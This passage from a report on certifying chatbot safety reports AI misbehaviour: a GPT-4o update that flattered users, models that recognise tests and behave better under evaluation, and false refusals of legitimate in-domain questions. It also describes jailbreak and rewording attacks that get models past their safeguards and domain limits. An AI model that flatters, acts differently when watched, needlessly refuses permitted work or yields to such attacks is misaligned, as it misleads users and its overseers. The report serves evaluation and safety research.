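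To find out how many such failures existing benchmarks miss, the researchers used each benchmark to write safety rules for the agent. A language model read every unsafe case in a benchmark and wrote a rule that would have prevented it, such as to confirm the recipient before a payment. The team reduced these rules to a short list and added them to the agent's instructions one at a time until the agent handled all the benchmark's cases safely. A program then generated 500 new cases with the same tools. The researchers counted a new case as missed by the benchmark if the agent still acted unsafely in it.

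They applied this to three benchmarks in 12 settings, such as email, health and travel. Their main finding is that the benchmarks miss more than 20% of unsafe behaviour, but the results vary widely. With three older, cheaper models, the uncovered share ranged from 5.6% to 78% of the generated cases. Among five stronger models, it ranged from 27.8% to 46.4% for Qwen3-32B and from 6.6% to 13.4% for GPT-5.

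These percentages don't measure how often agents fail in use, and they mix two problems. An agent may fail because the benchmark never suggested the right rule, or because the agent had the right rule and ignored it. Chen and colleagues' main judge is right 91.5% of the time, so a figure as low as 6.6% could consist largely of its mistakes. A second judge, based on GPT-4.1, also found more uncovered cases with the new method than with a simpler one, so the gaps are probably not just an artefact of the first judge.

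### What attackers find

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* graded 39 unnamed systems twice, once on plain hazardous prompts and once on prompts altered to bypass their safeguards. On the altered prompts, 35 of the 39 got a lower grade, six of them by two steps, and none scored above Good. The cut-offs on the published scale imply a reference system that gives violating answers about 15% of the time, so a system could be graded Good while giving violating answers to between 7.7% and 23.1% of prompts.

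Unlike a fixed set of attacks, human experts can study a system's refusal and try something else. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that its experts had found universal jailbreaks, which work for many different harmful requests, in every system they had tested. But jailbreaking had come to take more effort. For requests about biological weapons, the experts needed about ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. This is a large improvement, but it compares only two models on one kind of misuse, against which developers tend to use their strongest safeguards.

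Public competitions involve more testers, but with less expertise. The company Gray Swan AI ran one in 2025 with the institute's support. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 attempts, about one in 30, succeeded. Larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to break.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. For adversarial prompts, this cost is more useful than a failure rate, because a failure rate needs a distribution to sample from. A certificate could state that skilled attackers failed to break the system in 100 hours of work. But that result would hold only for the people who tried and the methods they knew. Once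 somebody publishes a working jailbreak, the next attacker can copy it for almost nothing.

### Two faults that appeared in use

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI later said that its automated tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. Part of the cause was probably a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

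Ten times as many prompts would have produced the same good results, because nobody was scoring the answers for flattery. Flattery is not among AILuminate's 12 hazards either. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers looked good.

The second fault appeared only after many messages. In August 2025, as the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. It said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide, but eventually give an answer that went against its safeguards.

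A test with one prompt and one answer cannot detect safeguards that weaken over a long conversation. Even if they stay equally strong throughout, a chatbot that fails once in 10,000 answers has about a 2% chance of failing somewhere in a conversation of 200 answers. If they weaken, the chance is higher. OpenAI later introduced parental controls and built a test from long, difficult conversations. In October 2025, it estimated that its newest model behaved as intended in more than 95% of them. OpenAI had picked these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the failure rate on this test is not the failure rate among users, but it does show that the problem, though smaller, remained.

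### When models recognise a test

Some evidence supports Arvan's worry that models behave well only while being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed language models 1,000 prompts and conversation records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

A model's ability to recognise tests makes their results misleading only if it also behaves differently in them. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. In about 13% of the conversations in one automated audit, the model wrote that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals that seemed to represent being tested, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good results had depended partly on recognising them as tests. The audit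 used extreme, invented scenarios, and the effect may be smaller for ordinary questions about painkillers.

Testers can make their prompts more realistic so that a chatbot is less likely to detect a test, or they can avoid the problem by grading real conversations. For example, a pharmacist can grade a random sample of conversations from last month's log. The chatbot wrote those answers to real customers before anyone had decided to grade them. This method works only after release and only for harms common enough to appear in a sample. For rare and catastrophic harms, testers have to write the scenarios themselves, and these are the tests a model is most likely to detect as artificial.

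### The case for broad testing

Despite these gaps, chatbots have become less likely to give harmful answers to standard prompts. Stanford HAI reports that most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, which combines five tests of bias, dangerous requests and needless refusals. Models from 2023 generally score lower. The scores are now so close that the test may no longer distinguish the leading models. Developers can also train on public questions, which would explain part of the rise.

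Reported incidents have also risen, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to the AI Incident Database, which collects cases of harm or near-harm from all kinds of AI. But many more people were using AI, and the database depends on what journalists notice, so the rise does not show that the tests are useless. Nobody knows how many incidents there were per million conversations.

Broad testing also finds faults in time to fix them. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, more than 50 outside experts tried to make it misbehave. The company used their findings in further training, and its published examples show the final version refusing requests that an early version had answered. In the more systematic audit of agent tests, rules drawn from known failures stopped all of the unsafe cases in the original benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues found that the agents still did their harmless tasks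 as well as before.

For certification, the most important question is whether such repairs carry over to cases that nobody tested. There is fair evidence that they do for new wordings. In the study of system cards, about 3,400 of the reworded prompts came from requests that the models had refused, and people confirmed a failure in only 19, or roughly one in 180. The true number is probably higher, since nobody checked for failures that the judges missed. But a model that had only memorised the benchmark's sentences would have failed far more often.

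The evidence for new situations is weaker. GPT-5 acted unsafely in at most 13.4% of the new agent cases after it received rules from the old ones, and Chen and colleagues think this is partly because it could generalise the rules. It might have done almost as well without them, because its developer had already trained it to be careful. Researchers would have to run the same cases with and without the rules to measure how much they helped.

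Transfer to a new hazard is even harder to demonstrate. A developer would have to leave one hazard, such as self-harm, out of both training and earlier testing, then measure how the model handles it. This is possible with a small research model, but an outside certifier usually cannot tell which hazards are new to a commercial chatbot because the developer does not publish the training data.

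## The case for certifying a chatbot only within a domain

A certifier who cannot tell how a chatbot will handle an untested hazard can limit the certificate to a domain that testers have described in advance, and the chatbot can decline everything else. Safety engineers, certification specialists and critics of general-purpose AI have argued for narrow claims of this kind for different reasons.

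### Drawing the boundary

"Questions about painkillers" is too vague to be a domain. Someone who picks any conversation from the log must be able to decide whether it belongs, so the definition has to fix the topics, the users, the setting, the languages and the actions the chatbot may take. The pharmacy chain could write it like this:

| Part | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
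| Topics | Choosing and taking the non-prescription painkillers that the chain sells | Prescription medicines, tax |
| Users | Adults asking about themselves | Parents asking about a child's dose |
| Setting | The chain's own app, with a pharmacist on call | The same model in another company's app |
| Languages | English and Spanish | All others |
| Permitted actions | Answering, linking to the package leaflet, calling the pharmacist | Placing an order, changing a customer's record |

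A conversation is inside the domain only if it meets all five conditions. A mother's question about how much ibuprofen to give her baby is about a non-prescription painkiller, but it falls outside the domain because the dose is for a child. Each condition also makes the product less useful. If each one independently excluded 5% of conversations, the chatbot would have to turn away about 23% of them.

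The makers of self-driving cars write similar definitions. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, defines an operational design domain as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, which can include places, times of day and types of road. Another glossary entry, *operational design domain*, gives the example of a system that drives only on freeways, in slow traffic, in fair weather and on well-maintained roads.

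Regulators tie their tests to this domain. Before a company can apply to deploy self-driving cars in California, the state's vehicle regulator, the DMV, requires it to certify at least 50,000 miles of autonomous driving on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain". This requirement makes companies test across the whole domain, but the mileage alone is weak evidence of safety. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that crashes happen less than once in about 16,700 miles.

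A product's intended use is the purpose, users and setting that its maker declares, and it can be much less specific than a domain. Nessler and colleagues criticise a draft of the EU's AI Act for relying on intended use. They imagine a knife for "cutting vegetables" whose makers tried it on some apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons. The knife then fails on one variety of apple, squashes crooked cucumbers and hardly works outside the kitchen. A tester needs a narrower question, such as how often the knife fails when someone prepares a meal in a private household in Europe. The answer would probably differ for restaurants or for households in China.

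In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed operational design domains for AI in general, taking the idea from a US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration report on self-driving cars. Khlaaf describes a domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system where harm can enter, characteristics such as age and disability, and assets such as data. Assessors work through the combinations and write down what could go wrong in each. A company that offers a model for several applications needs a separate assessment for each one, because the same fault can have different consequences in a bank and in a hospital.

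### Staying inside and being safe inside

A chatbot can stay in its domain and still be dangerous. A pharmacy's chatbot might refuse every question about tax but tell customers to double their dose of ibuprofen. It might also leave its domain harmlessly, by giving someone a pancake recipe. A certificate therefore needs one limit on leaving the domain and another on causing harm inside it.

Khlaaf makes a related distinction between a system's requirements, which describe what it is supposed to do, and its safety, which concerns the harm it may do even when it meets them. Showing that a chatbot answers only questions about painkillers confirms that it meets one of its requirements, but provides no evidence about whether the doses it gives are safe.

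A formula shows how the two limits combine:

P(harm) = (1 − q) × b + q × [ a × h + (1 − a) × r ]

Here *q* is the share of conversations outside the domain, and *b* is the failure rate inside it. The chatbot answers a share *a* of the outside questions when it should decline them, and it declines the rest. A share *h* of those answers and a share *r* of the refusals are harmful.

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has 10,000 conversations a week, and 5% of them are outside the domain. If it fails in 1 of every 1,000 conversations inside the domain, it has 9.5 failures a week there. It should decline all 500 outside questions, but suppose it answers 1 in 100 of them and one in five of those answers is harmful. That adds one failure. If 1 in 250 of the 495 refusals leaves someone in danger, that adds about two more. A perfect topic filter would prevent only the one harmful answer outside the domain,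 out of about 12.5 failures in total.

A certificate for a useful product also needs a limit on the false refusal rate, the share of legitimate in-domain requests that the chatbot rejects.

### The argument and its premises

The argument for narrow certification has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A bounded domain has a population of questions that testers can describe and sample.
2. Experts can say what a correct answer to these questions is.
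3. Engineers can list the harms that a wrong answer could cause.
4. The chatbot can refuse everything else.
5. Therefore tests on a sample of questions can support a meaningful claim about safety.

Nessler and colleagues defend the first premise with their procedure for drawing one random case at a time. Engineers can also describe a domain by its data. For machine learning in aircraft, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) sorts the data a system may receive in operation into categories and considers how each could affect the system. A pharmacy could sort its conversations in the same way, for example by separating short questions from long ones, or customers who mention other medicines from those who don't. It could then check whether its sample contains enough of each kind.

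The sample has to come from the chatbot's users, including those who misunderstand what it is for. Before launch there is no log, so the first certificate has to be based on a trial with a limited group of customers, who may differ from later ones.

For the second premise, *Powering LLM Regulation through Data* (Pasfield, 2025) proposes an exam for each use. Experts write typical questions with model answers, a scoring guide and a pass mark. The certifier publishes some of the questions so developers know what to expect, and keeps the rest secret for the exam. Experts grade the first candidates by hand, and a program can later do most of the grading. Pasfield compares this to the licence that a mental health professional needs before treating patients.

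However, the score on such an exam does not measure how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use, because experts choose the questions. Pasfield would keep replacing the secret questions, which reduces leaks into training but does not make the questions typical of what users ask. Testers could avoid both problems by drawing new questions from the log and grading the answers with Pasfield's scoring guide. Experts will find grading easier when a written reference gives the answer, such as the maximum dose on a package, than when they must judge whether a headache needs a doctor.

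For the third premise, listing harms, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that engineers ask what a careless or malicious person could do in the same job. A careless pharmacy assistant might confuse two products with similar names, and a malicious customer might be looking for a lethal dose. Engineers can set the tolerable failure rate by a similar comparison with people, although the public may accept fewer mistakes from a machine.

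Developers can list hazards for a general chatbot too. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of Tay, a Twitter bot with no particular subject, which Microsoft released in 2016 for "casual and playful conversation". Within a day, users had taught it to write racist messages, and Bloomfield and Rushby say Microsoft should have anticipated this. But a list of hazards for a general chatbot is much less likely to be complete than one for a chatbot limited to a single domain.

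Hazard lists for narrow systems can also have gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that applied a modern method of hazard analysis to a system for monitoring prescription drugs and a face recognition system used in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both. The narrow scope may have helped the analysts find these hazards, but earlier assessments with the same scope had missed them.

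Assessors with a complete list of hazards would still not know how likely each one is. In Khlaaf's procedure, they multiply the probability of each hazard by its severity, fix the worst problems and repeat the calculation until they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Khlaaf leaves estimating these probabilities to other work, because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns. For a chatbot, assessors would have to estimate them from sampled tests.

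Bloomfield and Rushby think that statistically valid testing could perhaps provide enough assurance for uses with no immediate risk to life, as long as its assumptions hold. They don't extend this to the most dangerous failures. A pharmacy could rely on such testing to limit unhelpful answers about side effects, but it would want a separate safeguard for lethal doses, such as a dose filter.

Gebru and Torres support the conclusion on different grounds. They urge researchers to stop trying to build artificial general intelligence and work instead on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper, quotes their description of current systems as "unscoped and thus unsafe". The word "thus" overstates the link, because a system without a defined scope could still be harmless even though testers may be unable to show that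 it is safe. Much of their paper argues that ideas from the eugenics movement lie behind the pursuit of general intelligence, but the point about testing does not depend on that history.

### Three hard cases

The fourth premise, that the chatbot can refuse everything else, assumes that refusing is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a faulty train, which fails safely by coming to a halt. A chatbot's refusal is usually safe too, but sometimes it does harm.

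A customer tells a bank's chatbot that he can't repay his loan and wants to die. If it replies that it can only help with banking, it has stayed in its domain but left a suicidal man without help. If it tries to counsel him, it is doing something nobody has tested. The bank could instead add a small emergency procedure to the domain, so that the chatbot gives him a crisis line number and calls a trained member of staff. Every narrow chatbot would need such a procedure, since people may mention suicide, chest pain or violence at home to any of them.

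The bank has to test this procedure separately. If 1 customer in 10,000 writes such a message, a random sample of 3,000 conversations has only a 26% chance of containing one. Testers would have to collect or write these messages, including indirect ones such as "my family would be better off without me". They would also need harmless messages such as "these fees are killing me" to see how often the chatbot raises a false alarm. False alarms matter less than missed emergencies, so the bank can make the detector very sensitive.

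In the next case, a chatbot is certified to answer parents' questions about feeding children under ten. A father pastes in his own blood test and asks whether his iron is too low and what he should eat. The topic is nutrition and the user is a parent, so a filter that checks only for these would let the question through. The chatbot might then judge an adult's result by values meant for children. Khlaaf's headings help here because they list the user separately from the person the output concerns and include age and health.

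Refusing does little harm in this case, provided that the chatbot detects the problem and refers the father to his doctor. Testers can check this by including many similar questions that fall just outside the domain. The right response is less clear when a breastfeeding mother asks about her own diet because it affects her baby. Experts have to settle such cases before the test begins. Otherwise each judge will draw the boundary in a different place, and nobody will know what a low rate of out-of-domain answers means.

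A conversation can also drift out of the domain gradually. A woman asks the pharmacy's chatbot which painkiller is best for a headache. She mentions that the headaches come from stress, that the stress comes from her divorce, and that her husband wants the house. She then describes his settlement offer, and her tenth message is just "Should I take it?" Each message follows from the one before, so a filter that compares neighbouring messages would not flag any of them. A filter that reads only the last message might treat it as a question about a tablet. The chatbot therefore has to check the whole conversation against the written definition of the domain at every turn.

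Bloomfield and Rushby describe how a self-driving system failed when it did not keep a consistent record. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its label for her between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", so it never correctly predicted her path. A chatbot that assigns a new topic to every message could similarly lose track of a conversation.

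If a filter misclassifies 1% of messages and its errors are independent, it makes at least one mistake in nearly 10% of ten-message conversations, so testers have to grade entire conversations.

### Adding certificates together

A domain can grow, as it has for self-driving cars. According to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), Waymo's first permit to test cars without a safety driver in California covered a mapped area and roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph. An August 2026 filing lists all speed limits and all types of road accessible for ride-hailing and deliveries (Waymo, 2026). The service area still has borders, but that month the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved extending it to more of Northern and Southern California. The authorities can also shrink a domain. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty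 Autonomous Trucks* reports that the DMV may restrict where, how fast and in what weather a company's vehicles drive.

An international standard, *Road Vehicles*, describes the domain of a "level 5" car, which can drive anywhere, as unlimited. A general-purpose chatbot is the conversational equivalent. A car does the same job on every road, with collisions as the main danger, but a chatbot that expands from painkillers to tax can cause different harms, and the certifier needs different experts.

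Suppose a company builds a general chatbot from 50 certified parts, each with a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. A program called a router sends each question to one of the parts. If the router chooses the wrong part in 1% of conversations, and one in 20 of these mistakes leads to a harmful answer, routing alone causes 5 failures in every 10,000 conversations. The whole chatbot could then fail about six times as often as any one part does on its own subject. To reduce routing failures to 1 in 10,000, the router would have to be wrong in only 0.2% of conversations.

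Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar design for cars. They divide driving into very small domains, such as heavy traffic and open highway, and give each its own emergency system. A detector recognises the current conditions and activates the matching system. They think engineers could show that this detector is reliable, perhaps without using AI, because its task seems fairly simple. A chatbot's router has a harder task because it has to identify what people mean. It may also fail on the same confusing questions that the certified parts answer badly, so the company can't multiply the two error rates to get the chance that both fail.

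Some questions involve several parts at once. A man with diabetes asks how to lose weight by fasting and how much insulin to take. The diet part describes a fast that is safe for most healthy adults, and the diabetes part confirms his usual dose. Each answer could pass when tested separately, but together they could cause dangerously low blood sugar. Bloomfield and Rushby note that complex systems often fail this way, through unexpected interactions between components that all work as specified.

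The number of combinations grows faster than the number of domains. With k domains there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Khlaaf suggests 17 broad areas of application, from health to law, which make 136 pairs. A thousand narrow topics make 499,500 pairs. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean tests per pair, so testing every pair of narrow topics would take about 15 billion tests. Conversations that combine three topics would require further tests. Testers could skip the many pairs that rarely occur or pose no danger, but someone would have to decide which ones to skip.

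Pasfield thinks it isn't feasible to certify every possible use of a language model and would start with the uses that matter most to society. One product could hold several certificates, for example as a mental health coach and as a dietary coach. Its other conversations would remain uncertified, or it would have to refuse them and would no longer be a general chatbot.

Broad testing addresses part of this problem, because a random sample of the complete system's conversations includes routing mistakes and mixed topics as often as they occur in use. But such a sample reveals little about any rare topic. A company with several certified parts could use both methods, testing each part on its own subject and then sampling conversations with the whole product.

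### People will ask general chatbots anyway

Narrow certification may also fail to protect most people. Someone with a rash at midnight will probably ask the general-purpose chatbot already on her phone. If regulators certify only specialised services, the product that receives most of the medical and legal questions may have no certificate. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge part of this difficulty. They note that a general tool serves many applications, so it faces more demands than any one of them and should perhaps meet a higher standard, even though that standard is harder to reach.

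Suppose 1% of a general chatbot's 1.2 billion weekly conversations are medical, and it gives harmful advice in 1 of every 1,000 of those, or 12,000 a week. If a certified medical service fails once in 10,000 conversations but attracts a tenth of these users, the total falls to 10,920. Reducing the general chatbot's failure rate by 20% instead would bring the total down to 9,600. On these invented but plausible figures, a modest improvement to the popular product prevents more than twice as much harm as an excellent specialised one.

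The popularity of general chatbots is a reason to make them safer, but it is not evidence that a certificate covering every topic would be true. Khlaaf's comparison with aircraft supports this point. Aviation authorities approve a particular design under particular requirements, and they have no standard procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Strong demand for such a vehicle would not make its safety any easier to prove.

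Pasfield's proposal suggests another reply, which is to certify the popular product for the subjects people ask about most. He compares testing only the underlying model to a drug regulator testing each ingredient but never the finished drug. A general chatbot could be certified for questions about painkillers but not for tax advice. Users would then have to know which answers the certificate covers, and a single badge on the home page could mislead them into trusting the tax advice as well. The product would therefore need to show during the conversation whether an answer is covered, which it could do only as reliably as its router recognises the topic.

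Gebru and Torres would rather have developers build well-scoped systems in the first place. If general chatbots disappeared or refused all medical questions, some people would ask a pharmacist or use a certified service. Others might turn to a less careful chatbot or delay getting help. Before imposing a general ban, a regulator could study this by having a chatbot refuse medical questions in one region and comparing what people do there and elsewhere.

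Regulators can also require a general chatbot's developer to test for known hazards, fix the faults and report incidents, even if they don't certify the chatbot as safe on every topic. A hospital or pharmacy that wants a stronger guarantee can ask for evidence of safety in its own domain.

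## Keeping a general model inside its domain

A pharmacy that wants a chatbot to answer questions about painkillers will probably use a general model rather than train its own. The general model can also write poems and explain tax law, so the pharmacy will try to make it decline questions on other topics. Narrow certification depends on how reliably the model declines them, because nobody has tested its answers to the ones it fails to decline. A stricter model usually also declines more legitimate questions, so testers have to measure both kinds of error.

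### Five ways to restrict a model

A company can intervene at different depths, from the text the model receives to the numbers inside it.

| Method | What the company does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tells the model what to answer and how to decline the rest | Permission to write the standing instructions |
| Classifier | Runs a second program that checks questions, answers or both | Examples from inside and outside the domain |
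| Fine-tuning | Trains the model to refuse out-of-domain requests | The same examples, and a way to train the model |
| Circuit breakers | Trains the model so that out-of-domain requests scramble its internal numbers | The same examples, the model's internals and careful tuning |
| Internal gate | Compares the model's internal activity with its usual activity on in-domain text | The model's internals and in-domain examples only |

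A system prompt that limits a model to its domain takes almost no effort to write. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024), researchers at IBM used one to tell a model to answer only requests about a given task and to reply "I cannot answer that" to all others. But the model receives this instruction as text, just like the customer's message, so a customer can sometimes write something that overrides it.

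A classifier can stop a question before the model answers it, and another can check the model's output for out-of-domain answers to questions that looked acceptable. Some classifiers, called probes, use the language model's internal numbers instead of the text. In the IBM version, a small network uses the average of these numbers in each layer to decide whether to accept the request, without changing the language model.

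Probes can also help when a question is on the right topic but the chatbot lacks the information to answer it. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot answers from package leaflets, and a customer asks about a herbal tea that the leaflet doesn't mention. *ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar test from news articles. Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, recognised that the article had no answer in 71% of cases with a basic prompt, and in 92% when told to reason step by step and to say so if it found no answer. These figures cover only unanswerable questions, so they don't show how often the model would wrongly say that an answer was missing. In a separate test with both answerable and unanswerable questions, a probe on a model with 3 billion parameters was about as accurate as much larger models asked directly whether a question was out of scope.

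Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it on in-domain requests with good answers and out-of-domain requests with a fixed refusal, much as in the first step of RLHF. In a variant called direct preference optimisation, trainers give the model a better and a worse answer to each request, with the refusal as the better answer to out-of-domain requests. The model learns to make the better answer more probable, without a separate reward model.

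Circuit breakers go deeper. Other researchers developed them to stop dangerous answers, and Yunis and colleagues adapted them to keep a model on its task. Let h(x) be the model's internal numbers for a request x before this training, and h′(x) the numbers after it. Training reduces a weighted sum of two losses:

in-domain loss = ‖h(x) − h′(x)‖²

out-of-domain loss = max(0, cos(h(x), h′(x)))

The in-domain loss is zero when training has not changed the numbers. The out-of-domain loss depends on the cosine between the original and new numbers, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a request for a poem originally produces the numbers (3, 4). If training doesn't change them, the loss is 1. If it changes them to (4, −3), the loss is 0, because 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0. The later layers can no longer use these numbers to write a poem, and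 the output often breaks down. When the researchers asked one such model for a letter to its younger self, it kept repeating "words" and "TV".

The researchers counted this gibberish as a refusal. It keeps the model from answering, but it would be a terrible reply to a customer with chest pain, so a pharmacy would have to detect the breakdown and show a proper message instead.

### How the examples affect the result

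Yunis and colleagues compared the methods on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning worked best when the out-of-domain training examples covered many kinds of request, but circuit breakers did better when the examples covered only a few. Fine-tuning first and then adding circuit breakers often kept the advantages of both.

The table below gives results for one of these models, Mistral-7B, in two jobs. In the first, it was supposed to do only language tasks, such as summarising articles and continuing stories, and in the second, only maths and programming. "New requests refused" is the share of out-of-domain requests the model refused when they were of a kind absent from its training.

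| Method | Language: false refusals | Language: new requests refused | Maths: false refusals | Maths: new requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| Preference optimisation | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

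After fine-tuning, the language model almost never refused a legitimate request, and it refused 95% of out-of-domain requests of the kinds it had seen in training. But when the out-of-domain requests were of new kinds, it still answered 72% of them. A developer could truthfully report the 95%, so a certifier should ask whether the test included kinds of request that were not in the training examples.

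The fine-tuned maths model refused 52% of the new requests, and the language model refused 28%. The maths model's training covered six kinds of out-of-domain request and the language model's only two, which fits the finding about variety, but their jobs also differed in other ways. Circuit breakers have the same false refusal rates as the system prompt because they preserve how the model already handled in-domain requests, including its mistakes.

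The researchers then attacked Mistral-7B, for example by inserting a false system prompt or by starting with a legitimate request and switching topics. Circuit breakers and probes resisted these attacks better than fine-tuning did, but no method came close to stopping all of them. Circuit breakers were also hard to tune, since a small change in the number of training steps could greatly change the results.

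### Gates that use internal features

All of these methods except the system prompt need examples of out-of-domain requests, and no company can collect every kind. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes a gate that needs only in-domain examples. The gate uses sparse autoencoders, separate networks that translate a layer's numbers into thousands of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often name what a feature represents, such as business acquisitions.

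For each text, the gate keeps the ten strongest features in every layer. It learns from in-domain texts which features in one layer tend to lead to which features in the next. It then scores a new text by averaging

−log p(j | i)

over all pairs of active features in neighbouring layers, where p(j | i) is the estimated probability of moving from feature i to feature j. A common pair with a probability of 0.08 contributes 2.5 to the average, and a rare pair with a probability of 0.0001 contributes 9.2. If the average is above a threshold, the gate rejects the text.

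The gate's threshold determines how many in-domain requests it wrongly refuses. Shaheen and Mendelson tested the gate on two open models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. When they set the threshold to catch 95% of out-of-domain texts, the gate also rejected between 3% and 83% of in-domain ones, depending on the dataset and the model. In one test, the gate had to accept requests such as those to play music or rate a book, and reject questions about the weather and restaurant bookings. With the smaller model, it wrongly rejected 15% of the in-domain requests.

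If the pharmacy's gate performed like this, then in a week with 10,000 conversations it would stop 475 of the 500 that were out of domain. It would also turn away about 1,425 of the 9,500 customers with legitimate questions. Most users ask about the right subject, so even a modest false refusal rate affects more people than a high rate of missed out-of-domain questions.

The gate did worst on a dataset with 150 narrowly defined purposes, where it rejected 83% of in-domain requests with the smaller model and 48% with the larger one. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are too coarse to represent such distinctions. An older method, which compares the original model's probabilities with those of a copy fine-tuned on in-domain text, did better than the gate when the out-of-domain texts came from entirely different sources, but worse at separating news topics.

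Some of the gate's apparent mistakes come from unclear boundaries between topics. The news dataset labels a report on Intel's profits as technology, but the gate classified it as business, as many readers would.

### OffTopicEval

The IBM experiments used small models and short system prompts. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested larger models with detailed instructions. They wrote system prompts that turned a general model into 21 agents, such as a bank assistant and a scheduler for medical appointments. Each prompt described the agent's role, what it could and could not do, how to resist manipulation and what to say when declining. The prompts also included examples.

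Each agent got 50 in-domain questions, and three people had to agree that each question belonged in the domain. It also got 3,351 out-of-domain questions from a collection of multiple-choice exams on subjects such as anatomy and world religions. The researchers asked these questions directly and then had a language model reword them to look in-domain without changing their meaning. The bank's helper might get an anatomy question worded as part of a customer enquiry. Including Chinese and Hindi versions, each model got more than 220,000 questions.

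The score combines the share A of in-domain questions that a model accepts with the average share R of out-of-domain questions that it refuses:

R = (direct questions refused + reworded questions refused) / 2

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

The score is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either share is low. Qwen-3 235B, the largest open model tested, accepted 99.05% of in-domain questions in English. It refused 99.32% of the direct out-of-domain questions but only 28.70% of the reworded ones, so R, the average of the two, is 64.01%. The model's score is therefore 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01), or 77.77.

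The team tested 20 open models. Its main comparison covers 12 of them, two from each of six families. On average, these accepted 88% of the in-domain questions in English and refused 70% of the direct out-of-domain questions and 26% of the reworded ones. For three large models, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B, rewording raised the average failure rate from 12.24% to 82.96%. (The paper's text gives 70.72% as the new rate, but according to its table, this is the size of the increase in percentage points.)

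Commercial models did better, especially the expensive ones.

| Model | Score | Legitimate questions refused | Direct out-of-domain questions answered | Reworded questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.5 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1 | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | 89.0 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.9 | 3.3% | 1.1% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.1 | 35.2% | 2.4% | 7.3% |
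| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60.1 | 0.1% | 92.1% | 22.0% |

Models with similar scores can have opposite faults. GPT-4o mini refused 35% of legitimate questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused only 3% but answered most of the reworded out-of-domain questions. A pharmacy choosing between them needs separate rates for legitimate questions refused and out-of-domain questions answered. It would also need a new test if it switched to a cheaper model from the same developer, since Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92% of the direct out-of-domain questions and Claude Opus 4.1 answered 5%.

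All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may score higher. Even the best scores apply only to the questions tested. With a further rewording, Lei and colleagues got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to answer a programming question outside their agents' domains.

The test also doesn't show how often a pharmacy's chatbot would leave its domain in practice, because few customers disguise an anatomy question. Most of its answers outside the domain would be harmless. Lei and colleagues argue that an agent that answers a forbidden but harmless question has lost control and may also break more important rules. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether models that answer exam questions also give more dangerous answers.

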